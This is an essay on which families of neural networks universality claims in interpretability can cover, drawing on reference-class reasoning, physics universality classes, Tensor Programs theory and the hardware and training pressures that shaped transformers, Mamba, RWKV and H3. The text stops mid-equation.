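# Which Neural Networks Are Universality Claims About?

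## What does it mean to say that neural networks share a behavior?

In deep learning, a universality claim is a statement that trained neural networks share some property despite differences in architecture, random seed, data or size. Researchers have made such claims about the outputs of networks, the concepts their internal activity encodes, the algorithms they run, and numerical regularities in how they train. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, relies heavily on these claims. Rai, Zhou and colleagues point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) that many interpretability studies used toy or small models. If the structures in those models are universal, the findings also apply to large models that nobody has examined, but otherwise researchers have to redo much of the work for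 each model.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a deep learning system by four components. The architecture is the fixed pattern of computation that uses the weights. The data are the examples the network trains on. The task is an objective, usually a loss, which is a number that falls as the network does better on the data. The learning rule determines how the weights change at each step, typically by a small move in the direction that lowers the loss, and includes a recipe for drawing the starting weights at random. Training applies this rule repeatedly. The random seed determines the random draws, and therefore the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in seed end with different weights, even when they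 perform equally well.

### The architectures

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. For each token, attention scores how well that token matches itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those positions. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Because attention can reach any earlier token directly, the model has to store information for every token so far, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

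Neither part overwrites the token's representation. Each adds to it. In the notation of Rai and colleagues, the vector for a token after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where a is the output of attention and f the output of the feed-forward block. This running sum is the residual stream, and later layers can read from it whatever earlier layers put there. Two more terms are useful here. The token mixer is the part of a layer that moves information between positions, which in a transformer is attention. The backbone is everything else: the residual stream, the normalization steps that keep the numbers in a workable range, the feed-forward blocks and their order. An engineer can replace the token mixer and leave the backbone alone.

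A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time, using each token to update a vector of fixed size called the state. Everything it retains from earlier text has to fit in that vector. The best-known version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the state to keep, how much to write and how much to pass on. The gates depend on the network's previous output through a nonlinear function, so the steps have to be computed in order. This makes training on long sequences slow on hardware built to do many things at once.

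State-space models also carry the past in a fixed-size state. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, describes the best known of them, Mamba, as compressing past context into a recurrent state, in contrast to attention, whose cost grows with the square of the text's length. The difference from an LSTM lies in the update. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write it, for token i within one layer, as

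h(i) = F_a(c(i)) ∘ h(i−1) + F_b(c(i)),

where c(i) comes from the current token and a few just before it, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The old state enters only through a multiplication and an addition, and the multiplier does not depend on the old state. A computer can therefore group a long chain of updates however it likes, much as it can add a column of numbers in chunks, and run the chunks in parallel. A Mamba layer also adds its output to a residual stream, as a transformer layer does.

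A mixture of experts usually changes the feed-forward part of a transformer and leaves attention and the residual stream as they were. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have far more weights than it uses on any one token.

### Where the word comes from

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "universality" to interpretability. The last of the essay's three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that responds to some recognizable property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces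 the idea of universality to earlier work on "convergent learning", which found that many neurons in a network correlate strongly with neurons in a retrained copy.

Physicists have used the word "universality" in a technical sense since the 1970s. *Idealizations and Analogies* (Rodriguez, 2021) gives the standard case. As a liquid and its vapor approach the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between them follows a power law, shrinking to zero in proportion to |(T − T_c)/T_c|^β. The critical temperature varies widely between substances (17 °C for xenon, −229 °C for neon), but the exponent β is about 0.33 for all of them. It is also about 0.33 for the magnetization of a magnet with a single preferred axis, near the temperature at which its magnetism disappears, and for the degree of order in certain two-element alloys.

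These materials have almost nothing in common at the scale of atoms, but physicists can explain why they belong to the same class. For systems whose parts interact only over short distances, essentially two features determine the exponents: the number of dimensions of space and the number of components in the quantity that tracks the transition. Fluids, single-axis magnets and binary alloys all have three dimensions and one component. Superfluid helium has different exponents and belongs to another class. As Kadanoff (2009) explains in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, a physicist can therefore study the simplest model that shows the phenomenon and expect the answer to hold for complicated materials. Interpretability researchers hope to do the same with neural networks, but they have no comparable rule for which networks belong to the class.

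### Four things that networks might share

Sharing a behavior can mean producing the same outputs from the same input. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave different diffusion models the same starting noise and compared the images. They scored each pair of models by the fraction of 10,000 noise samples for which a copy-detection network rated the two images more than 0.6 similar. Among seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the least similar pair scored 0.7. Most of the seven were U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again, and one was a transformer. The team did not find this agreement in GANs or VAEs, two other families of image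 generator. When diffusion models filled in missing parts of images, the scores stayed high among U-Nets and among transformers but dropped notably between the two groups.

Sharing a behavior can mean having the same internal features. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They called their evidence "anecdotal", and all four networks are convolutional. They also warned that correlated firing is weak evidence that two neurons detect the same feature, since a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would often fire together.

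*The same circuits.* A transformer that has seen the tokens A B earlier in a text, and now sees A again, tends to predict B. Using evidence from 34 transformers, Olsson and colleagues traced this to a pair of attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). The first head copies into each position information about the previous token. The second, in a later layer, uses that information to find the position after the earlier A, which holds B, and raises the probability of B. They call the second one an induction head. One-layer transformers do not have induction heads, because the circuit needs heads in two different layers. Induction heads are defined in terms of attention, so the definition excludes LSTMs. Before asking whether an LSTM has the same circuit, someone would have to restate the claim in terms of what the circuit does.

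Networks can share a behavior by following the same quantitative law. Simon and colleagues give the example of sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. When researchers trained three architectures by plain gradient descent on the full dataset, sharpness rose and then hovered at or just above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the size of each step. Theory explains this value. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows once λ exceeds 2/η. Scaling laws are a looser case. Within an architectural family, the loss falls as a power of compute, data and network size, but nobody can reliably predict the exponents in advance, and Simon and colleagues allow that they may depend on the architecture and the optimizer. Universality in physics means equal exponents, so a shared power-law form with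 different exponents is a much weaker finding.

### The case for universality in deep learning

Simon and colleagues make the broadest recent argument that such claims are true, as part of their case that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. They argue from three viewpoints, one of which is performance. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on vision tasks when researchers match compute, data and training recipe. The diffusion result goes further, because the U-Nets and transformers produce near-identical images from the same noise. Simon and colleagues take this as a strong sign that different architectures have similar inductive biases (tendencies to learn some functions rather than others).

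Shared behavior can also be studied by looking at the data. No learning method can generalize on completely arbitrary data, so deep learning must rely on structure that its datasets have in common. Many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra and structure at several scales. Word frequencies in many natural and artificial languages also follow a power law, known as Zipf's law.

The last way to compare networks is by their internal representations. These look similar across seeds, widths and architectures, and even between vision and language models. The similarity grows as models get larger and better, and some researchers extrapolate this trend to a single "Platonic" representation.

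These three supports may not be independent, since the paper suggests that similar representations may result from similar data.

They report that universal phenomena have appeared increasingly as applied deep learning "has scaled up and converged on best practices." This timing also matters because networks built with the same practices have much in common besides the fact that they learn. They add that nobody fully knows the range of settings in which representations converge, and that the apparent convergence depends on how similarity is measured.

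### Similar compared with what?

A similarity score between networks of different architectures is only informative next to the seed baseline, which is the similarity between two networks of the same architecture trained from different random starts. Suppose a transformer and a Mamba score 0.7 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. If two transformers trained from different seeds score 0.72, the change of architecture made little difference, but if they score 0.95, it made a large one. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in their study of Mamba and Pythia, a family of openly available transformers. They reasoned that a Mamba differs from a given Pythia in every way that a reseeded Pythia does, and also in architecture, so the gap between the two scores estimates the effect of architecture.

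The baseline also depends on the property being compared. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention heads that focus on the previous token in nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads tended to appear at about the same point in training, around 1,000 steps, but the layers they appeared in varied considerably more. The claim that such heads always sit in the same layer is already doubtful for models that differ only in seed, so finding them in a different layer of another architecture would be little evidence that architecture matters.

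Researchers who want to credit learning with a similarity score also have to check what score untrained networks would give. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measures how far networks agree on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbors. Among untrained vision networks, two seeds of one architecture overlapped by 0.83 on average, and networks from different families by about 0.54. Training does change which inputs are neighbors, since the overlap between trained and untrained networks was near zero.

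Studies that use baselines of this kind differ on whether architecture matters. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that architectural family is the main predictor of similarity among vision models, with transformers in a tight cluster and convolutional networks in a looser one. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which covers 162 models, concludes that universality is not tied to any architecture class. Both can be right, because families might share many individual dimensions and still differ in overall geometry.

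### The form of the claim

Written out, a universality claim has this shape:

For every architecture a in a set A, training a on data D yields property P.

A careful version of the claim would add "for most seeds". If P is a relation, such as producing the same images, the claim is about every pair of architectures in A. The set A is the claim's reference class, and the networks researchers have tested are a sample from it.

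How much a universality claim asserts depends on which networks it covers. For example, the claim that all transformers have induction heads is false, because one-layer transformers lack them. The claim that all transformers with at least two layers have them is plausible, but it implies nothing about recurrent networks. A claim could also cover anything from the models in commercial use to every architecture that anyone could write down, and the same experiments would support some of these claims far better than others.

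Authors usually specify P with some care and often specify D, but they rarely state A. For example, Olah and colleagues wrote of "models and tasks", and Zhang and colleagues describe their result as holding "irrespective of network architectures", based on U-Nets and transformers. Trott does state it, limiting the reference class to seeds of four Pythia models, and asks what would count as a representative sample of language models. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem what the "representation universality classes" are.

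## Which set of networks could such a claim be about?

Every network belongs to many sets, and a property can be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing between such sets the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn gave the example of estimating how likely a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis is to reach sixty-one. The man belongs to two classes, fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with tuberculosis, and the share who live that long differs between them.

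Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of this problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. He concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. The man has one chance of survival given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has tuberculosis. Someone who has to act still needs to decide which of these to use.

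The same goes for networks. Each Pythia model is at once a multi-layer transformer, a network with a residual stream, and a differentiable program. Induction heads are presumably present in nearly all multi-layer transformers but in a far smaller share of differentiable programs. Unlike with Englishmen, there is also no agreed way to count networks. It is unclear, for example, whether a transformer with 13 layers is a different architecture from one with 12. Until someone chooses a probability distribution over architectures, "most architectures have property P" has no definite meaning. "Every architecture in A has P" doesn't require counting, but a single exception refutes it.

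### Five candidate populations

The widest candidate is every differentiable program, meaning any computation with adjustable numbers, or weights, where a computer can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the output. Counterexamples are easy to find. For example, a program that multiplies all its weights by zero is differentiable but never learns anything. Only a property that follows from differentiability itself could hold throughout this class, so the claim would mainly interest a theorist looking for something close to a mathematical identity. Experiments do not meaningfully sample the class.

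A more useful class is every architecture that gradient descent can train. "Can train" needs a definition, such as getting well below the loss of the best constant guess within a fixed budget, and which architectures qualify will depend on the optimizer and the starting weights. A counterexample would be a network that learns the task but lacks P. People who want to attribute a property to learning itself need a claim this broad, as do neuroscientists who hope that findings about artificial networks will apply to brains (which may not learn by gradient descent). Simon and colleagues seem to want something a little narrower. They expect their theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases" and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. Evidence for the whole trainable class is limited because researchers have mostly tested convolutional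 networks and transformers, with a few state-space models and older recurrent networks.

One can narrow this class to the architectures that reach a given loss on given data. A counterexample is then a pair of networks with equal loss, only one of which has P. This class suits anyone who thinks that a task determines its solution. The "Platonic" extrapolation also belongs here, because it concerns what happens as models get better. Conditioning on performance is defensible, but the choice of threshold matters a great deal. With a lenient threshold, the class is nearly as wide as the trainable one. As the threshold tightens, architectures drop out, and a universality claim can become true just because the exceptions have been excluded. Comparisons at matched performance exist for vision. For language, nearly all the models with the lowest losses are transformers or close relatives, so experiments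 there have little architectural variety to sample.

The claim could also be about the architectures in published or deployed use. This class may be wide enough for an auditor, a regulator, or an engineer who wants to know whether a monitoring tool built for one commercial model will work on the next. One released model without P is a counterexample. Current evidence covers this class better than any other, although outsiders can only examine the internals of models whose weights are public. Whether one counts architectures or users also matters, because a property could hold in the models that almost everybody uses and fail in most of the designs in the literature.

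The last candidate is the set of architectures that people will use in the future, which only partly overlaps with the present set. Safety researchers often need claims about this set, because they develop methods for systems that do not exist yet. Nobody can sample it or produce a counterexample from it today. The best anyone can do is argue that whatever keeps an architecture in use now will continue to favor architectures with P.

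### One finding in two classes

A result about the limits of language models shows how much the choice of class can matter. In the task it concerns, each token describes a way of rearranging five cups in a row, and after reading the whole sequence the model has to give the final order, one of 120 possibilities. Algebraists call this the word problem for S₅, the group of all rearrangements of five objects. Let P be the property that, with a fixed number of layers, no setting of the weights solves the problem for sequences of every length.

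Transformers and state-space models like Mamba have this property, given standard assumptions about numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Both can only compute functions in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, and the cup problem probably lies outside it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) also proves that either of two small changes to a state-space model removes the limit. One puts a nonlinearity into the state update, and the other lets the current token choose a full matrix that multiplies the old state. With either change, a single layer is enough. A full matrix helps because it can move a value from one slot of the state to another, just as a shuffle moves a cup, whereas multiplying entry by entry leaves every value in its slot. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) likewise traces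 its negative results to updates that, unlike those of LSTMs, are linear and act on each entry separately.

So a researcher who tested only transformers and Mambas, the two kinds of model Wang and colleagues studied, would find P in every network, however many they tested. The claim is still false of trainable architectures in general, because an LSTM can keep track of the cups and gradient descent trains LSTMs without much trouble.

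The exceptions are also missing from the narrower class for a reason. In this case, the requirement that gets an architecture into use also favors the property under study. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* points out that an architecture has to run in parallel on practical hardware to be useful in a large language model. Architectures in TC⁰ meet this requirement by design. A model that multiplies by full matrices could still meet it, with the number of sequential steps growing only logarithmically with the text's length, but long products of matrices may make its gradients vanish or explode. It is much less clear how to parallelize the version with a nonlinearity at all.

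### How physicists fix the class

Physicists avoid most of this trouble because they can say what determines a system's universality class. *Is higher-order physics different?* (2026) lists five factors: the dimension of space, the symmetry of the quantity that tracks the transition, the range over which the system's parts interact, what the system conserves, and whether it contains disorder.

The same paper gives an example of a universality claim that states which systems it covers. Some systems have an absorbing state, which they can enter but never leave, as when an epidemic dies out completely. The Janssen–Grassberger conjecture states that a continuous transition into a single absorbing state belongs to the directed percolation class if the tracked quantity has one component, the interactions are short-range, and there is no further symmetry, conservation law or frozen-in disorder.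 These conditions determine what counts as a counterexample. An epidemic on a grid where some sites are permanently more infectious than others may well behave differently, but that would not refute the conjecture, because permanent differences between sites are frozen-in disorder.

The list comes from a technique called the renormalization group. A physicist repeatedly averages over the smallest details of a system and tracks which properties still affect its behavior at large scales. Most stop mattering, and those that remain define the class. *Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) bases an account of scientific explanation on this technique. It argues that a drastically simplified model explains a real fluid because we have a separate account of why the details that distinguish systems in the class make no difference, not because the model and the fluid have features in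 common. Other philosophers object that the technique cannot supply this account by itself, and that simple models can explain without it. Whoever is right about explanation, extrapolation is harder without such an account, because we need to know which details are irrelevant to know which untested systems will behave like the tested ones.

Batterman (2017) argues in *Universality and RG Explanations* that universality implies a behavior is stable when the system is perturbed, and that this stability needs explaining. This suggests an experiment on networks that doesn't require a survey of architectures. One could start from a transformer, change one component at a time and record when P disappears. This would give some idea of which components belong on the list, but only for architectures fairly close to the transformer.

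### Theorems about any expressible architecture

Some work in deep learning theory does state which networks its claims cover. The Tensor Programs series, for example, covers architectures whose computation can be written in a certain formal language. *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) introduced a version of this language called NETSOR. A NETSOR program starts with random matrices and vectors and builds new vectors with three operations: multiplying a vector by a matrix, adding vectors with constant coefficients, and applying a function to each coordinate. One step of a simple recurrent network uses all three. It multiplies the old state by a matrix W, adds the new input and a bias, and applies a nonlinearity. The next step uses W again, which Yang's proof allows but the standard proof for feed-forward networks does not.

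The theorem has three main conditions. The entries of each matrix are independent Gaussian draws with variance σ²/n, where n is the width of the network. The nonlinearities grow more slowly than the exponential of a square, and n goes to infinity. The outputs of the network on any finite set of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and one can compute its covariance from the program. With an extension for attention and layer normalization, the result covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers and any combination of their parts. Yang checked it on four architectures by drawing 100 random networks at each of nine widths from 32 to 8,192. The gap between the measured and predicted covariances shrank roughly as one over the square root of the width. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) has since given a theory of how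 fast random networks approach the limit.

This universality claim covers a huge set A of untrained networks, but the property P they share is modest. The distribution is Gaussian for every network in A, with a covariance that depends on the architecture, much as power laws can have different exponents.

Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, extended the approach to training. They call a statement architecturally universal if it holds for any "reasonable" architecture, and they define "reasonable" as expressible in Tensor Programs. Their theorem concerns the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. As width goes to infinity, with suitable scaling, the kernel stops depending on the random draw of the weights and stays fixed throughout training. With a squared loss and very small steps, the outputs on the training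 set then follow

f(t) − f\* = e^(−ηKt) (f(0) − f\*),

where f\* is the vector of correct answers, K the fixed kernel and η the learning rate. The error decays exponentially, at rates that K determines.

The theorem holds depth, data and training time fixed while the width n grows, so it does not cover networks that get deeper as they get wider. More importantly for interpretability, each training step changes a hidden activation by an amount of order 1/√n. This change vanishes in the limit, so the hidden features stay as they were at random initialization. The theorem applies to almost every architecture used in 2021, but only in a regime where networks do not learn the features that most universality claims are about.

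*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) had already shown that features do change in the infinite-width limit under a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization (μP), and that the Tensor Programs technique can derive the training dynamics there too.

*Tensor Programs III* (2020) describes the Tensor Programs language as able to express "practically all" of modern deep learning, and Yang and Littwin wrote that their notion "covers present (and, we expect, future) architectures comprehensively." But Vankadara, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models* that Tensor Programs cannot represent structured state space models such as Mamba. They attribute this to Mamba's HiPPO matrix, a specially structured matrix that helps the state summarize the past, and to its selection mechanism, which lets the current token control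 the state update. In practice, μP does not produce feature learning in these models as they get wider, so Vankadara and colleagues had to derive the correct scaling by other means.

The theorems still hold for every architecture they cover, but this case shows that extending a claim from current architectures to future ones is risky, even with an unusually careful definition of the class. That definition also made it possible for others to prove that Mamba was outside the class.

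### A theory for any smooth map

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, leave the architecture unspecified and make an assumption about the function it computes. They cut a network at some hidden layer into an encoder, which maps inputs to internal representations, and a decoder, which maps representations to outputs, and assume that both are smooth. Then they consider two training examples whose representations lie close together. Near those points, straight-line approximations of both maps are good enough. The main modeling step is to treat gradient descent as if it acted directly on the slopes of these approximations, with no constraint from the way the weights produce them. All the details of the architecture then reduce to two numbers, an effective learning rate for the encoder and another for the decoder, which the researchers fit to the training curves.

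If the initial weights are small, the predicted squared distance between the two representations after training is

‖dh‖² = √(τ_y/τ_h) · ‖x₂ − x₁‖ · ‖y₂ − y₁‖,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, y₁ and y₂ the target outputs, and 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y the effective learning rates of the encoder and decoder. When two inputs have the same target, the last factor is zero and their representations should merge. If the initial weights are large, the distance instead depends on the inputs and the random start, and if they are very large, the approximation fails altogether.

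The theory matched the training curves of a fully connected network with 20 layers of 500 units, and of variants with other connections and nonlinearities. All of these were modifications of one default network, trained on two examples. In the default network, the theory fit well only in the later half of the layers. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the predicted distances between 100 images correlated at 0.70 with those in a four-layer network. The researchers see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets.

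Van Rossem and Saxe also found a case where their theory fails. The XOR task has four inputs, each a pair of bits, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The theory predicts that at small initial weights, each pair of inputs with the same output will merge. Both pairs merged in the 20-layer network, but only one did in a two-layer network. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to the smaller network's lack of flexibility, which is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in how they define their class. There is no test for whether an architecture is "large and complex enough" to behave like an arbitrary smooth map, whereas anyone can check whether a computation fits the rules of NETSOR. If the only way to tell is to see whether the theory fits, no network can be a counterexample.

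### What are the universality classes?

Simon and colleagues end their list of open problems with representation universality classes (Open Direction 10). They treat this as another way of asking for the largest range of experimental settings in which representations converge. Both answers would be useful, but they differ. Testing more settings produces a catalog of architectures that agree, while a universality class in the physicist's sense comes with a rule that predicts whether the next architecture will agree too. *Is higher-order physics different?* recalls that physicists faced this choice before and developed a classification. Hohenberg and Halperin sorted the dynamics of systems near phase transitions into models labeled A to J, according to the symmetry of the tracked quantity and what the system conserves.

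Deep learning has at least one result of this kind. The learning rate and other settings can scale with width in many ways, but Simon and colleagues report that every scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial leads to one of two limits, in which the features either stay frozen or evolve. A few exponents determine which limit applies. This result classifies ways of scaling a network, not architectures, and the standard recipe for the evolving case fails for Mamba.

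For representations, the first obstacle is deciding what P is. Physicists compare exponents, which are single numbers, but representations have no such standard measure. Two architectures might fall into the same class on one measure and different classes on another. Simon and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty.

They also argue that behavior shared across many systems should depend mainly on the features those systems have in common. That is a sensible way to look for the list, but most of the networks researchers have tested also share residual connections and normalization layers, and nearly all train efficiently on the same kind of hardware.

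## How did the architectures we study come to be the ones that survived?

Researchers can only compare the internals of networks that somebody has already trained at a useful size. An architecture usually gets that far if it trains in parallel on GPUs, stays stable as it grows, works with training settings that engineers developed for transformers, and scores well on tests that transformers are good at. These requirements determine which designs are available to study, although none of them concerns internal features or circuits.

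In *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024), Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen compared how well transformers and recurrent models predict human reading times and brain responses. They chose Mamba and RWKV (2023) as the recurrent models because both perform about as well as transformers of similar size. All the models had trained on the same text, which made the comparison clean, but it did not include LSTMs, long a standard model in that field.

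### Fitting the hardware

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight affects the loss, by the 1960s and deep convolutional networks by the 1980s. But ordinary processors were slow at multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Researchers only got deep networks to work well after they repurposed GPUs, which were designed for graphics. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

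Hooker also gives a more recent example of an architecture that lost out, capsule networks, which were designed for vision and meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks. They use some unusual operations, and they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Since then, hardware has become more specialized for transformers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a component called the Transformer Engine. According to Hooker's essay, this was likely because a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers optimize for models that already have commercial uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the field could concentrate even more on transformers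 and neglect models that lack efficient hardware, such as text diffusion models. In *All in on MatMul?*, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) call this risk an "innovation monoculture". Seol, an independent researcher, goes further in *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) and argues that the field "mistook convenience for a discovery about intelligence."

Algorithms can also influence which hardware succeeds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would help create a market for it. But people who propose alternatives to the transformer tend to stress that their designs also suit GPUs. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a network of purely local updates that might suit future chips, but also says that the network trains as "a standard CNN" with full GPU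 parallelism. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) presents a brain-inspired language model and says it keeps several of the transformer's advantages, including parallel training.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues came close to running the experiment that Hooker thought was missing. In *ParaRNN* (2025), they write that the linear state update of state-space models is "dictated by necessity rather than choice". They found a way to compute nonlinear updates in parallel too. For a recurrent network with update h(i) = f(h(i−1), x(i)), they treat the whole sequence as one system of equations,

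h(i) − f(h(i−1), x(i)) = 0 for every position i,

guess all the states at once, and improve the guess with Newton's method. Each round of improvement amounts to running a linear recurrence, which a GPU can do in parallel. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tried.

They could then train a version of the LSTM with about 7 billion weights. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size and 8.62 for Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba (lower is better). This suggests that LSTMs fell out of use at least partly because they were slow to train, rather than because they are bad at modeling language.

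But the LSTM that passed the hardware filter was a modified version. To keep the computation manageable, Danieli and colleagues replaced the full matrices in the LSTM's gates with diagonal ones, so each entry of the state updates without input from the others, as in Mamba. They also used the new cell in place of attention in a transformer backbone and added two parts of Mamba's design.

### Training like a transformer

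Peng, Alcaide and colleagues built RWKV to be a recurrent network that trains like a transformer. In *RWKV* (2023), they describe it as combining "the efficient parallelizable training of transformers with the efficient inference of RNNs", and one of the paper's section titles is "Transformer-like Training". In place of attention, RWKV takes a weighted average of earlier values, in which the value from position i has, at position t, a weight proportional to

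e^(−(t−1−i)w + k(i)).

Here k(i) depends on the token at position i and the one before it, and w is a learned rate of decay. The current token gets a separate weight. Since the weight of an earlier token depends only on those two tokens and on how long ago it came, the model can keep running totals instead of storing the whole text. During training, the large matrix multiplications run for all positions at once, and only a sum that takes little compute has to be done in order.

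To keep training stable, the team also used layer normalization and set most weights to zero at the start, so that each block initially changes its input very little. They trained models with up to 14 billion weights.

Peng and colleagues then trained 45 models to check that RWKV's loss falls with compute as it does for transformers. Earlier work had reported that LSTMs do not strictly follow this law, so they presented the result as an advantage of RWKV. *The Dragon Hatchling* also lists scaling laws among the advantages it keeps. A shared scaling law is one of the properties that universality claims are about, and these designers checked for it before publishing. A recurrent architecture that scaled differently would probably have attracted less interest.

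Designers also borrow training settings. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the Mamba architecture and compared it with rivals at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, taking the numbers of layers and widths from GPT-3. Gu and Dao trained Mamba, the strongest transformer and two other rivals with an "improved recipe" inspired by PaLM and LLaMa, two families of large transformers. The recipe had a peak learning rate five times that of GPT-3, a simpler form of normalization, no bias terms, and different optimizer settings. RWKV, another rival, kept most of its own training settings.

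This is good experimental practice, since otherwise differences in training could be mistaken for differences in architecture. Gu and Dao tested the recipe's effect on Hyena, an architecture that mixes tokens with long convolutions. The new recipe alone improved it a lot. Replacing its convolution with one from an earlier state-space model then made little difference. If a recipe matters more than some architectural changes, an architecture that needs an unusual recipe is at a serious disadvantage.

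Okpekpe and Orvieto show how easily this can happen in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (2025), a study of more than 3,000 training runs. On associative recall, where a model sees key–value pairs and must return the value of a queried key, transformers did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly in a narrow window. An earlier study had tried a coarser set of learning rates that could miss this window, so Mamba seemed to struggle with long sequences that it can handle when properly tuned. Mamba was by then well known enough for someone to check, but an obscure architecture with an equally narrow window might never have been published.

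### Recall as a design target

Associative recall has also guided the design of new architectures. It is closely related to what induction heads do in transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues used both recall and an induction task in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) to find out why state-space models lagged behind attention on language. These are the accuracies they report for two-layer models, in percent:

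| Task | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that two earlier state-space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, lacked the ability to remember a token that follows a particular event and the ability to compare tokens across the sequence. They built a layer, H3, that is "explicitly designed for these abilities." It combines two state-space models. The state of the first shifts by one slot at each step, so it holds the most recent tokens, while the second can hold information for the whole sequence. Multiplications between them act as gates, which let a value into the second model's state if the token before it was the right key and let it out when that key appears again.

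Recall is useful for predicting text, so selecting for it is arguably not the same as selecting for resemblance to transformers. On a collection of web pages, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, close to the transformer's 20.6 and well ahead of S4D's 24.9. Still, researchers came to target recall by studying transformers. And because Fu and colleagues designed H3 to be capable of recall, its success at recall is weak evidence that language data would lead any architecture to the same ability.

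H3 also had to fit the hardware. An A100, the GPU generation before the H100, can do 312 trillion operations per second with its matrix-multiplication units and about 40 trillion at the same precision without them. State-space models then relied on Fourier transforms, which standard software ran without these units. Fu and colleagues rewrote the transform as a series of matrix multiplications. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap to attention in language modeling, and calls H3's software a direct predecessor of later hardware-aware code.

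Mamba came about in a similar way. Gu and Dao used an induction task and a copying task as running examples, and argued that earlier state-space models failed on them because those models treated every token the same way. They let the current token control the state update instead. This ruled out the convolutions that had made earlier models fast to train, so they wrote an algorithm that keeps the large state in the GPU's fastest memory.

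The GPU determined one dimension of the Based architecture, the size of its attention window. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested existing token mixers on a version of associative recall with many queries, and found that within each type, a larger state nearly always meant better recall. Their architecture combines two efficient forms of attention: a linear approximation that covers the whole text with a fixed-size state, and exact attention over a short window of recent tokens. Popular models use windows of thousands of tokens, but Arora and colleagues chose 64. An H100 takes about as long to multiply 64 × 64 matrices as 16 × 16 ones, so a window of 64 took little more time than a smaller one.

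These designs also share authors. Dao co-wrote both the H3 and Mamba papers, and two of his H3 co-authors also worked on Based.

### What the survivors share

Since transformers and Mamba both add to a residual stream, one rule describes both:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l)),

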